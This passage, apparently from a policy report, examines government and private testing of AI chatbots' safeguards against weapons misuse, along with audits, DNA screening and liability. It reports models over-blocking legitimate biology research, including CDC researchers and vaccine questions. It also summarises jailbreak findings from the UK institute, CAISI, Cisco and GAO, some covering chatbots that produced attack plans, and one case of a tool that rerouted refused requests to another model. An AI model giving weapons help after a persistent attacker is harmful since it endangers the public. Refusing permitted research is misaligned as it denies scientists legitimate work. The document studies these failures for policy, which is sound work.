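The institute's tests have led to repairs. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, covering ChatGPT Agent (a version that can operate a computer) and GPT-5. OpenAI responded by fixing software, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. To make the tests more demanding, it had given the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the programs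 that monitor conversations.

Anthropic published a similar account the same month. British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak that its filters could not detect. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack instead of blocking the one example.

Both accounts come from the companies, which could have left out any reports they ignored. The accounts are still better evidence than anything available for compulsory private audits, since the first Illinois audit is more than a year away. They also show that a tester without legal powers can get a willing company to change its product.

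The institute is less useful to a customer choosing between chatbots. When it first published test results, in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colour. It has named models in other reports, but a company that shares its unreleased safeguards will usually want a say in what the institute publishes.

### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI is part of NIST. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration has renamed it twice since then, but its job is much the same.

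On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented this as a change of direction for an administration that had earlier played down safety.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies may take part.

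CAISI can best find out what a model knows about weapons by testing a version without safeguards. To learn whether the safeguards work, it also has to attack the version that customers will use. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a company doesn't have to act on the findings. In 2025, though, CAISI reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over what the agent was doing, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

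CAISI's most critical public reports have been about Chinese models, which it could download without anyone's permission. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Buyers need this kind of result. CAISI published another evaluation of a DeepSeek model on 1 May 2026.

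In June, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that publishing the findings helps other researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

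### The June 2026 order

The order grew out of alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. After the model's restricted release in April 2026, the White House briefly considered a compulsory review. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing future models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The order Trump signed on 2 June is much milder.

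The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets a developer ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks can repair their systems before hackers get the same tools. The process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

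The order also has little to do with dangerous answers. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is "covered" based on its hacking ability, which the government measures with classified tests. A chatbot that explained nerve agents accurately but was bad at hacking would not be covered. The order gives the Commerce Department and NIST a consulting role but doesn't mention CAISI. Developers can still bring their models to CAISI for tests on chemical and biological weapons under the separate agreements.

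The administration settled the details of the hacking tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. According to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), a White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished more than a month later.

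It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, as FAR.AI does with its successful jailbreaks. The case for keeping the framework secret is weaker, because companies, customers and members of Congress cannot judge a test without knowing roughly what it covers and what counts as failing.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union has given its testers legal powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Companies' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so until then attackers can still turn to older models that don't yet have to meet the rules.

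The act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The American state laws start at 10^26 calculations, and CSIS finds that the EU covers more models and a wider range of harms than any current American state law.

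If the AI Office has doubts about a model, it can demand documents from the company. If these do not settle the matter, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The company has to provide access, which may include source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access or disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, far more than Illinois's $1 million.

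The act does not require developers to get permission before they release a model. The AI Office also has to consult a board of representatives from the member states before any evaluation. These powers are therefore better suited to dealing with a company that persistently neglects its safeguards than with a new jailbreak.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The act gives little detail about what good safeguards look like. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do.

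Signatories must examine every model with systemic risk for four specific risks, and look for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Ordinary explosives are not on the list. A company might add them, but the act's idea of systemic risk concerns large-scale harm, so the EU may have much the same gap as Illinois over instructions for a single bomb.

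The code requires safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model, given how the company releases it. Besides the familiar layers of safeguards, it suggests releasing the model in stages. The company must test whether the safeguards work as planned, how someone could get around them and how likely they are to weaken over time. The company reports the results to the AI Office, normally by the day the model goes on sale.

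Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning. The code sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks and no minimum number of hours that safeguards must resist an expert. Officials at the AI Office can challenge a weak limit, which no one can do under California's SB 53, but the code gives them no numerical standard to cite.

The act doesn't require outside evaluations, and CSIS notes that the question was controversial in Europe too. But under the code, a signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own staff. The outsiders need expertise in the subject and good information security, and the company must give them enough access, time and information to do the work.

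A signatory may do without them in two situations. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. This is sensible for a small update, provided the company has checked that the new model is no more capable and its safeguards are no weaker. The company needs to check this separately for each subject, as Grok 4.5 showed.

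The other exception applies when the company has looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few people can test a model's knowledge of nerve agents, so some exception of this kind was probably unavoidable. But the company judges who is qualified, so it could avoid finding anyone by setting very demanding requirements.

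After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. SecureBio needed this kind of access to find the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Access, publication and stopping a release

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compel access? | No | No | Yes, and refusal can bring a fine |
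| Can it publish a failure? | Yes in principle, but it relies on the companies' cooperation and has sometimes withheld names | It has done so for Chinese models, but stopped publishing in 2026 | The act does not require it to publish its evaluations, and it must protect trade secrets |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | Not by withholding permission, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

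Suppose each of these bodies discovered that Northmere's homework product made the model too dangerous. The British institute would tell Northmere but could not force it to act. CAISI would do the same, and might not be free to tell the public. If the model counts as one with systemic risk, the AI Office could demand the contract with the homework firm, and the Commission could order Northmere to add account checks or take the model off the European market. That could take months, so a warning from the British institute would probably work faster if Northmere cared at all about its reputation.

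The American government can interrupt a release by other means. Straight Arrow News reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. But this was an export control, which CAISI cannot impose, and it did not stop Americans from using the models, even to seek help making a poison.

Among the government testing bodies, the EU's AI Office has the strongest powers but the least access to secret knowledge. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the office has no nuclear laboratory of its own to consult. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with AI safety, including tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. CAISI, by contrast, can consult the people who look after nuclear weapons but can't make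 a company do anything.

### Too few staff

If CAISI spent all of its $10 million a year on the $1 million audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, it could pay for ten a year. This supports their doubt that most governments can keep enough specialists.

The British institute is fairly good evidence that government bodies can do the testing despite civil service pay. It has hired people from leading companies and found weaknesses that the companies' own staff had missed. CAISI can also borrow specialists from other agencies through TRAINS. OpenAI, which CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reports, although a company might well prefer a well-funded tester with no powers to a poorly funded one with many.

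Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out CAISI's current responsibilities, so even a budget as large as its British counterpart's might not give it the authority to do its job. An administration can change those responsibilities without asking Congress.

### Political control

CAISI's recent history makes this objection hard to dismiss. The administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and was the third testing chief to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News. The Commerce Department then said it might name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by November.

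Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

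A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both may be true, but the worry about muted findings remains, because a prominent, well-funded agency can still keep quiet about what it finds.

A better reply is to separate the testers from the officials who decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the NSA director both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do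 not depend on money from AI developers.

The proposal concerns hacking tests, but it would suit weapons knowledge equally well. It would keep the government's classified expertise without letting the administration in power control the test. The agencies would still make the final decision, though, and they could withhold a bad result unless Congress required a public summary with the dangerous details removed.

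Politics can also affect the British and EU bodies. British ministers changed their institute's priorities when they renamed it, and the European Commission, which has to decide whether to fine American AI companies, also negotiates trade with the American government. So far neither body has had nearly as much turnover as CAISI.

### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

The British institute and CAISI can see an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. They therefore have a reason to be lenient, as does an auditor who wants to keep a client. The September accord doesn't change this, although Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

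Supporters reply that companies have good reasons to cooperate. They get free expert attacks on their safeguards and classified advice they cannot buy, and a company that suddenly withdrew would have to explain why. This argument seems right for companies that already take safeguards seriously, but it is less reassuring about the others, whose chatbots most need testing.

A government doesn't need permission to test a chatbot that is already on sale, as GAO's covert tests showed. American car regulators similarly crash-test cars and publish the results. Testing from the outside would catch many jailbreaks, but too late to prevent the release of an unsafe chatbot.

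The remaining reply is to make access compulsory, as the EU has. The draft Great American AI Act would have done so only partly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that developers would have had to report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. CAISI's director could also have ordered extra audits after an incident or a major change to a model. But private IVOs would have carried out those audits, and the draft's programme for government testing of models was voluntary.

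## The case against requiring audits

The draft Great American AI Act, which relied on private auditors, met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Many of the critics discussed below accept that chatbots sometimes give dangerous help, but doubt that an audit would do much about it.

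### Audits before standards

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association of software companies, opposed both of California's audit laws before Governor Newsom signed them. On 14 August 2026, it said the bills "put the cart before the horse" and would add to fragmentation, since California would run its own regime while national and international bodies were still writing standards (BSA, 2026).

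Eleven days later, BSA (2026) gave its reasons in a letter to SB 813's author. It said California was about to start designating auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an outside check or what the auditors should look for. Auditing methods are still developing and vary with the system and the risk, so a state that designates auditors now may favour whichever methods already exist. Companies may also feel they need a designated auditor even where something else would work better. BSA would rather leave the standards to international bodies such as ISO, whose joint committee on AI has already published more than 20.

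SIIA, another software trade group, said earlier that California's SB 1047 could fragment the rules and that oversight belonged at the federal level. The worry is reasonable if many states act separately. If all 50 required their own $1 million audit, a company with $500 million in yearly revenue would spend 10% of it on audits. So far only Illinois requires an audit, and states could avoid most of the duplication by accepting one another's reports.

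Waiting for international standards would not solve the problem that BSA describes, because neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ETSI's standard sets a pass mark for dangerous answers. Compulsory audits might also speed up the writing of standards. In 1933 the United States began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, and the accounting profession's first standards committee began issuing bulletins only in 1939. But accountants already had centuries of experience in counting money, and nobody has comparable experience of measuring resistance to jailbreaks.

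BSA's position on standards is also a little awkward. In its letter, BSA complains that SB 813 refers to "identified standards" without explaining who identifies them, but it also welcomes the amendment, made the day before, that removed the state's duty to write minimum standards.

OpenAI belongs to BSA but supported both laws, and it asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Asking for national requirements is a consistent response to fragmentation, which is a reason to prefer one federal audit to many state ones but doesn't justify having no audits.

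BSA proposes risk management programmes and impact assessments instead of audits. In these, a company writes down the harm its system might do and how it will prevent it, so the company would still be judging its own work. BSA also recommends them mainly for AI that makes important decisions about consumers, which is a different problem from a chatbot that explains how to make a poison.

### What a certificate would tell people

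A customer who hears that a state-designated auditor has approved a chatbot will probably conclude that the chatbot is safe. BSA warns that the designation gives an auditor credibility with customers, courts and the public. Yet SB 813 does not require applicants for designation to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The state agency must consider an applicant's expertise, but it decides how much is enough.

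Official recognition has misled people before. American regulators formally recognised a small number of credit rating agencies, and banks and pension funds relied on their ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave their highest rating to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Some investors would probably have examined the securities more closely if nobody had rated them.

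Defining a pass is also hard when nobody can make a chatbot unbreakable. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, PBS reported. The export control on foreign access followed, and Anthropic cut off Americans as well, saying it had no other way to comply. In a statement quoted in NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use*, the company objected that recalling models over one narrow potential jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

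Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was probably right. Every system that the UK AI Security Institute had examined by late 2025 could be jailbroken, so an auditor who failed models for having any jailbreak would have passed none of them. Allowing a few jailbreaks would mean certifying models that somebody could break the next day.

Certificates could also protect careless companies in court. The law firm Pillsbury suggested that an early version of SB 813 might give certified developers an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts behind it are true. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. BSA still expects companies to buy audits to protect themselves, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. It asked the legislature to say that going without an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. Worse, a company could shop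 for the easiest auditor and show the result to a jury.

Supporters of audits have a good reply to part of this. Instead of a seal, an auditor can publish a report stating which versions the team attacked, for how long, what kind of attacker it imitated, and how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels meant to show how much the auditor took on trust. Going without an audit doesn't make customers suitably cautious either, since they still have the company's own assurances, with less evidence behind them.

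The reply works better for the Illinois law, which makes companies publish a redacted audit report, than for California's, which lets a company advertise its state-designated auditor while keeping the report private. Even in Illinois, most people will hear only that the company passed the audit.

### The models an auditor would not see

If an audited chatbot refuses a request, the user can ask another chatbot. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). In one, researchers asked for help with a grant proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic blocked the request and later discovered that the researchers were using an outside platform that automatically sent rejected requests to another AI model (Fox Business, *Anthropic says it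 blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*). If the second model answered, Claude's safeguards delayed the researchers by only a few seconds.

Users could turn to a second model that nobody monitors. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot filter their questions or ban them. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, describes how the most capable commercial models may give rise to cheap open-weight copies, from which users can remove the refusals. Users of dark LLMs, which are already on sale, can skip that step. Security professionals made a similar argument about hacking when they opposed the restrictions on Fable 5. According to Digital Health Insights' summary, they argued that attackers would use foreign or open-weight models that American export controls cannot reach.

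Evidence suggests that an open-weight model's safeguards may not last long. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Protection from filtering the training data lasted much longer in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, but those models were small.

Evidence about what open-weight models can do in dangerous fields was more reassuring in 2025 than it is now. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that August, its staff altered a copy to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The altered copy still did worse than o3, a commercial model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk.

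Commercial models have since become much more capable. Anthropic says that Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. Pearl guesses that bad actors could be able to buy uncensored versions of models like this in perhaps two years. It could happen sooner, because in late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The same gap would mean an open-weight equivalent of Fable 5 between October 2026 and February 2027. That estimate concerns general ability, though, and an open-weight model could be further behind in biology. The public has less evidence on this than it did a year ago because CAISI no longer publishes its tests of Chinese models, many of which are open-weight.

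In the invented Northmere audit, safeguards would prevent fewer attacks if attackers could switch to an open-weight model. Northmere's chatbot would add 0.187 successful attacks a year without safeguards, and its app adds 0.032 with them, so the safeguards prevent 0.155. Suppose an open-weight model gives attackers half as much help as Northmere's unprotected chatbot, and every attacker knows about it. They would use it instead and add about 0.094 attacks a year, so Northmere's safeguards would prevent only about 0.093. If the open-weight model were just as helpful as Northmere's unprotected chatbot, the safeguards would prevent nothing.

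Audits of the large companies are therefore most useful while those companies are well ahead, and become less useful as open-weight models catch up. They would still help, because not every attacker knows about the alternatives or can run them. Pearl cites a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, so plenty of people with such questions start with the best-known product.

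An audit law can also cover some open-weight models. The Illinois thresholds depend on revenue and computation, so a company above both would need an audit even if it gave its model away. The auditor should test such a model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did. This should happen before release, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Illinois requires a yearly audit, which may come after release. The audit also doesn't cover a small service that sells another company's model with the refusals removed, or a foreign company that ignores American law.

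### A million harmless messages

A filter that makes very few mistakes can still block a large number of people. Suppose a filter wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless messages, and users send a billion of them:

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000

Suppose a filter checks a billion harmless messages and wrongly stops a million of them. If users also send 1,000 dangerous messages and the filter stops 95% of them, or 950, only about one in every 1,050 stopped messages is dangerous. For wrong stops to be as few as correct ones, the filter would have to be wrong about only about one harmless message in a million. At the refusal rate Anthropic reported for its improved classifiers, a billion ordinary exchanges would lead to 500,000 refusals.

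The average error rate also doesn't show which users get blocked. If a million of those billion messages came from professional biologists, a filter that blocked all of those messages and no others would have the same error rate of 0.1%. The biologists could not use the product, and most other customers would never notice.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its classifiers sent those questions to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Joseph Perla, a founder quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), said some developers' customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

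In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The reduction was mostly in questions about everyday matters such as lab results and symptoms. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

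Anthropic reports an 85% cut but does not give two numbers an auditor would ask for: the share of harmless questions the classifier still diverts, and how many more dangerous ones it now misses. Anthropic says only that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports a case of over-blocking in which Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. Fortune (2026) covered the CDC's response to the outbreak in May. Claude's filters were also stopping harmless questions about the virus at the time. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum user called pell asked Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine and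 received a notice that the safety filters had paused the chat, with an offer to continue on an older model.

The reported block on CDC researchers is plausible but unconfirmed, however. The CDC belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, which had told its employees to stop using Claude, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* dates Trump's ban on federal use of Claude to February 2026. A judge blocked the ban in March and an appeals court sided with the military in April, so it isn't clear whether CDC staff could officially use Claude in May. The Next Web's article draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, but neither Pearl's summary of that reporting nor The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* mentions the CDC. The Next Web also does not say how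 many researchers were affected or whether their work was delayed.

Opponents of compulsory audits can argue that audits would make over-blocking worse. A company can be fined if an auditor finds a nerve-agent question its chatbot should have blocked, but not for turning away a virologist, so blocking more is safer for the company. This is a serious objection to a badly designed audit, such as one that applied only FAR.AI's Minimal Standard.

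But companies over-block without audits too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its broad filter a month before Illinois passed its law. Commercial pressure can also push companies to block less. The Decoder relays a report that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The executives may well have chosen the right balance, but outsiders cannot tell. An audit that measured how often a model refuses harmless questions and how often it answers dangerous ones would let outsiders see, and a standard could set a limit on each.

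Anthropic's longer-term answer is to give scientists separate access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets professionals use some Claude models with looser safeguards for biology. This should help most researchers, but checking someone's profession does not reveal what they plan to do, and the five worrying cases that Anthropic reported in September all involved scientists.

### DNA orders, materials and lawsuits

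Instructions for making a pathogen are harmless until somebody acts on them, which requires materials. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that companies sell synthetic DNA and RNA directly to consumers online, and that a scientist can split a sensitive project into parts and pay private laboratories to do them. Some people would therefore rather check these orders than audit chatbots.

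A DNA supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. When the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the material before filling or refusing the order. The check is the same whether the customer got the idea from ChatGPT, an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards or a textbook, so screening largely avoids the limited reach that weakens audits.

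But not all suppliers screen DNA orders well. Gounder writes that American DNA screening and the federal rules for risky research have gaps. The 2024 federal framework applied only to buyers with federal research money. To test the system, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that screening software missed many toxin genes that AI had redesigned. After a repair, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Screening evidently needs red-teaming and outside checks as much as chatbots do.

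Screening would also work well alongside safeguards. In the Northmere example, attackers would succeed 0.2 times a year with an unprotected chatbot and 0.045 times with the company's safeguards. If screening stopped 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed (another invented figure), attackers would succeed 0.04 times a year with screening alone, slightly less often than with safeguards alone. With both, they would succeed 0.009 times a year, or about once every 110 years. This assumes that the two defences fail independently, which is a bit optimistic, since a person who gets past a chatbot's safeguards might then ask it how to get past the screening.

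The equivalent for bombs is controlling the ingredients. European Union law bars shops from selling certain explosive ingredients to the public above set concentrations and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. These rules cover the ordinary bombs that the Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act leave out. In the United States, by contrast, Congress let the federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants expire in July 2023. Controls on materials do little to prevent hacking, which requires only a computer, or shootings in countries where guns are easy to buy.

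A legislature that could pass only one new measure against engineered pathogens should probably choose compulsory DNA screening. Screening applies whichever model someone used, and it interferes less with the questions researchers can ask. It can't replace safeguards against other dangers, so it can't replace audits of those safeguards either.

Liability would instead make companies pay when their chatbots contribute to harm. A company that expects to lose lawsuits over such harm has a reason to strengthen its safeguards beforehand, and it can choose the cheapest way to do so without a regulator's instructions. The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are already testing a similar approach, although their complaint is that the company failed to warn the police.

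Lawsuits work badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If an epidemic would cost $100 billion, Northmere's 0.032 extra attacks a year would cause $3.2 billion in expected damage a year. But if Northmere has only $5 billion to lose, its own expected loss is at most $160 million a year, a twentieth of the damage. The victims would also have to prove that the chatbot's answer made a difference, perhaps years later and against a company that holds most of the evidence. And liability encourages over-blocking even more than audits do, since the victims of a poisoning can sue, while patients whose vaccine arrived late will probably never know that a filter contributed to the delay.

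Legislators could fix the first problem by requiring AI companies to carry insurance. That would bring back audits, because an insurer setting Northmere's premium would have to send someone to inspect the homework product.

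## How often safeguards fail, and how much harm follows

An insurer setting Northmere's premium would want to know how often the safeguards fail and how much harm the failures cause. Outsiders have studied how often safeguards fail many times, and their results mostly reflect badly on the companies. The resulting harm is much harder to study, because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon and then measure the harm it does. People on both sides of the argument about audits sometimes treat evidence on one question as if it answered the other.

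### Four chatbots, four plans

GAO's covert tests of spring 2026 come closest to what a malicious customer would experience. GAO chose its two scenarios, a bomb and an attack on the electrical grid, after talking to experts. It identified the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 from usage statistics, then randomly assigned each to a scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

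Every platform's safeguards reacted, but GAO's staff still got a plan from each in under 12 hours. Both bomb plans specified a place in a major American city and an exact date and time, and both grid plans specified particular substations. GAO labels the platforms A to D in its results, so readers cannot match the results to companies. Even with the names, readers could not rank the companies, because GAO tested each platform on only one scenario.

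GAO considered the plans broadly viable but did not validate every step, according to Radar Digital. That leaves some doubt, particularly about the bomb plans, because one technical mistake can make a plan fail even if its target and timetable are sensible.

Four successes out of four also don't mean that anyone who tries will succeed. GAO's staff had no reason to fear the police, so a suspended account was only a nuisance to them, but it might prompt a nervous amateur to stop. GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. But its staff used only common techniques, which makes the result more worrying than if specialists had succeeded with a jailbreak they had invented.

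Officials from the four companies generally told GAO that they would continue to improve the safety of their platforms. They gave no deadline or measure, so it would be hard to tell later whether they had done it.

### Fifteen models and a persistent attacker

Cisco, which makes networking equipment and also sells AI security products, has published far more numbers. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) describes attacks on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco's researchers sent each model 2,006 single messages meant to draw out something harmful. They also held a total of 1,456 longer conversations across the models, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal and try again. Those conversations contained 6,986 attempts.

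| Model | Single messages that succeeded | Attempts in longer conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
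| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The other five models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, gave way to between 12% and 14% of the attempts in longer conversations.

GPT-5.4 rarely fails in the first column but fails nine times as often in the second. Amazon's Nova models fail more often in the first. An attacker can use whichever approach works, so the higher of a model's two figures is the better guide. For Nova 2 Lite, that is the third of single messages that got through, rather than the 7.9% in the second column. The second column may also understate the risk, because it counts attempts, and a conversation held nearly five on average. The share of conversations in which the attacker eventually got something harmful could be much higher.

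Cisco's success rates cover every kind of harmful content, including profanity, hate speech and specialised advice, not just weapons questions, although The Next Web's headline puts the 88% beside "bioweapon queries". Results varied widely by subject. Across all the models, 61% of 75 attempts about murder succeeded, compared with 4% of 54 about bomb threats. Cisco also deliberately chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the extra filters that a finished product may have. Conley and Chang warn against reading the rates as a measure of how often such failures happen in the real world.

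The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Chang said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. The Next Web's summary includes neither a success rate for this test nor an assessment of how useful the answers would have been to an attacker.

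Cisco concludes that customers need protection outside the model, and the findings feed into its own security product, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). This commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work, though the UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, also found that it could break every system it examined.

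### What biologists got out of chatbots

In April 2026 the New York Times described more than a dozen conversations that biosecurity experts had with chatbots (The Star reprinted the article). Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied several of them, with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic and received 8,000 words of instructions. He thought the instructions could have helped someone considerably, despite containing errors.

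David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had a similar experience with a chatbot that an AI company had hired him to test before release. The chatbot gave him parts of an attack plan that he had not thought to ask about. The company then added some safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product publicly.

Some of these failures took little skill to produce. ChatGPT told Esvelt it would not help with one request because the answer would be too easy to misuse, and then answered it. Claude refused the newspaper's questions about a threat to crops but offered to continue on an older model, which answered in detail. Anthropic said it offers the older model deliberately because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. In this conversation the older model provided more than the newer one, though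 Anthropic's claim may be true on average.

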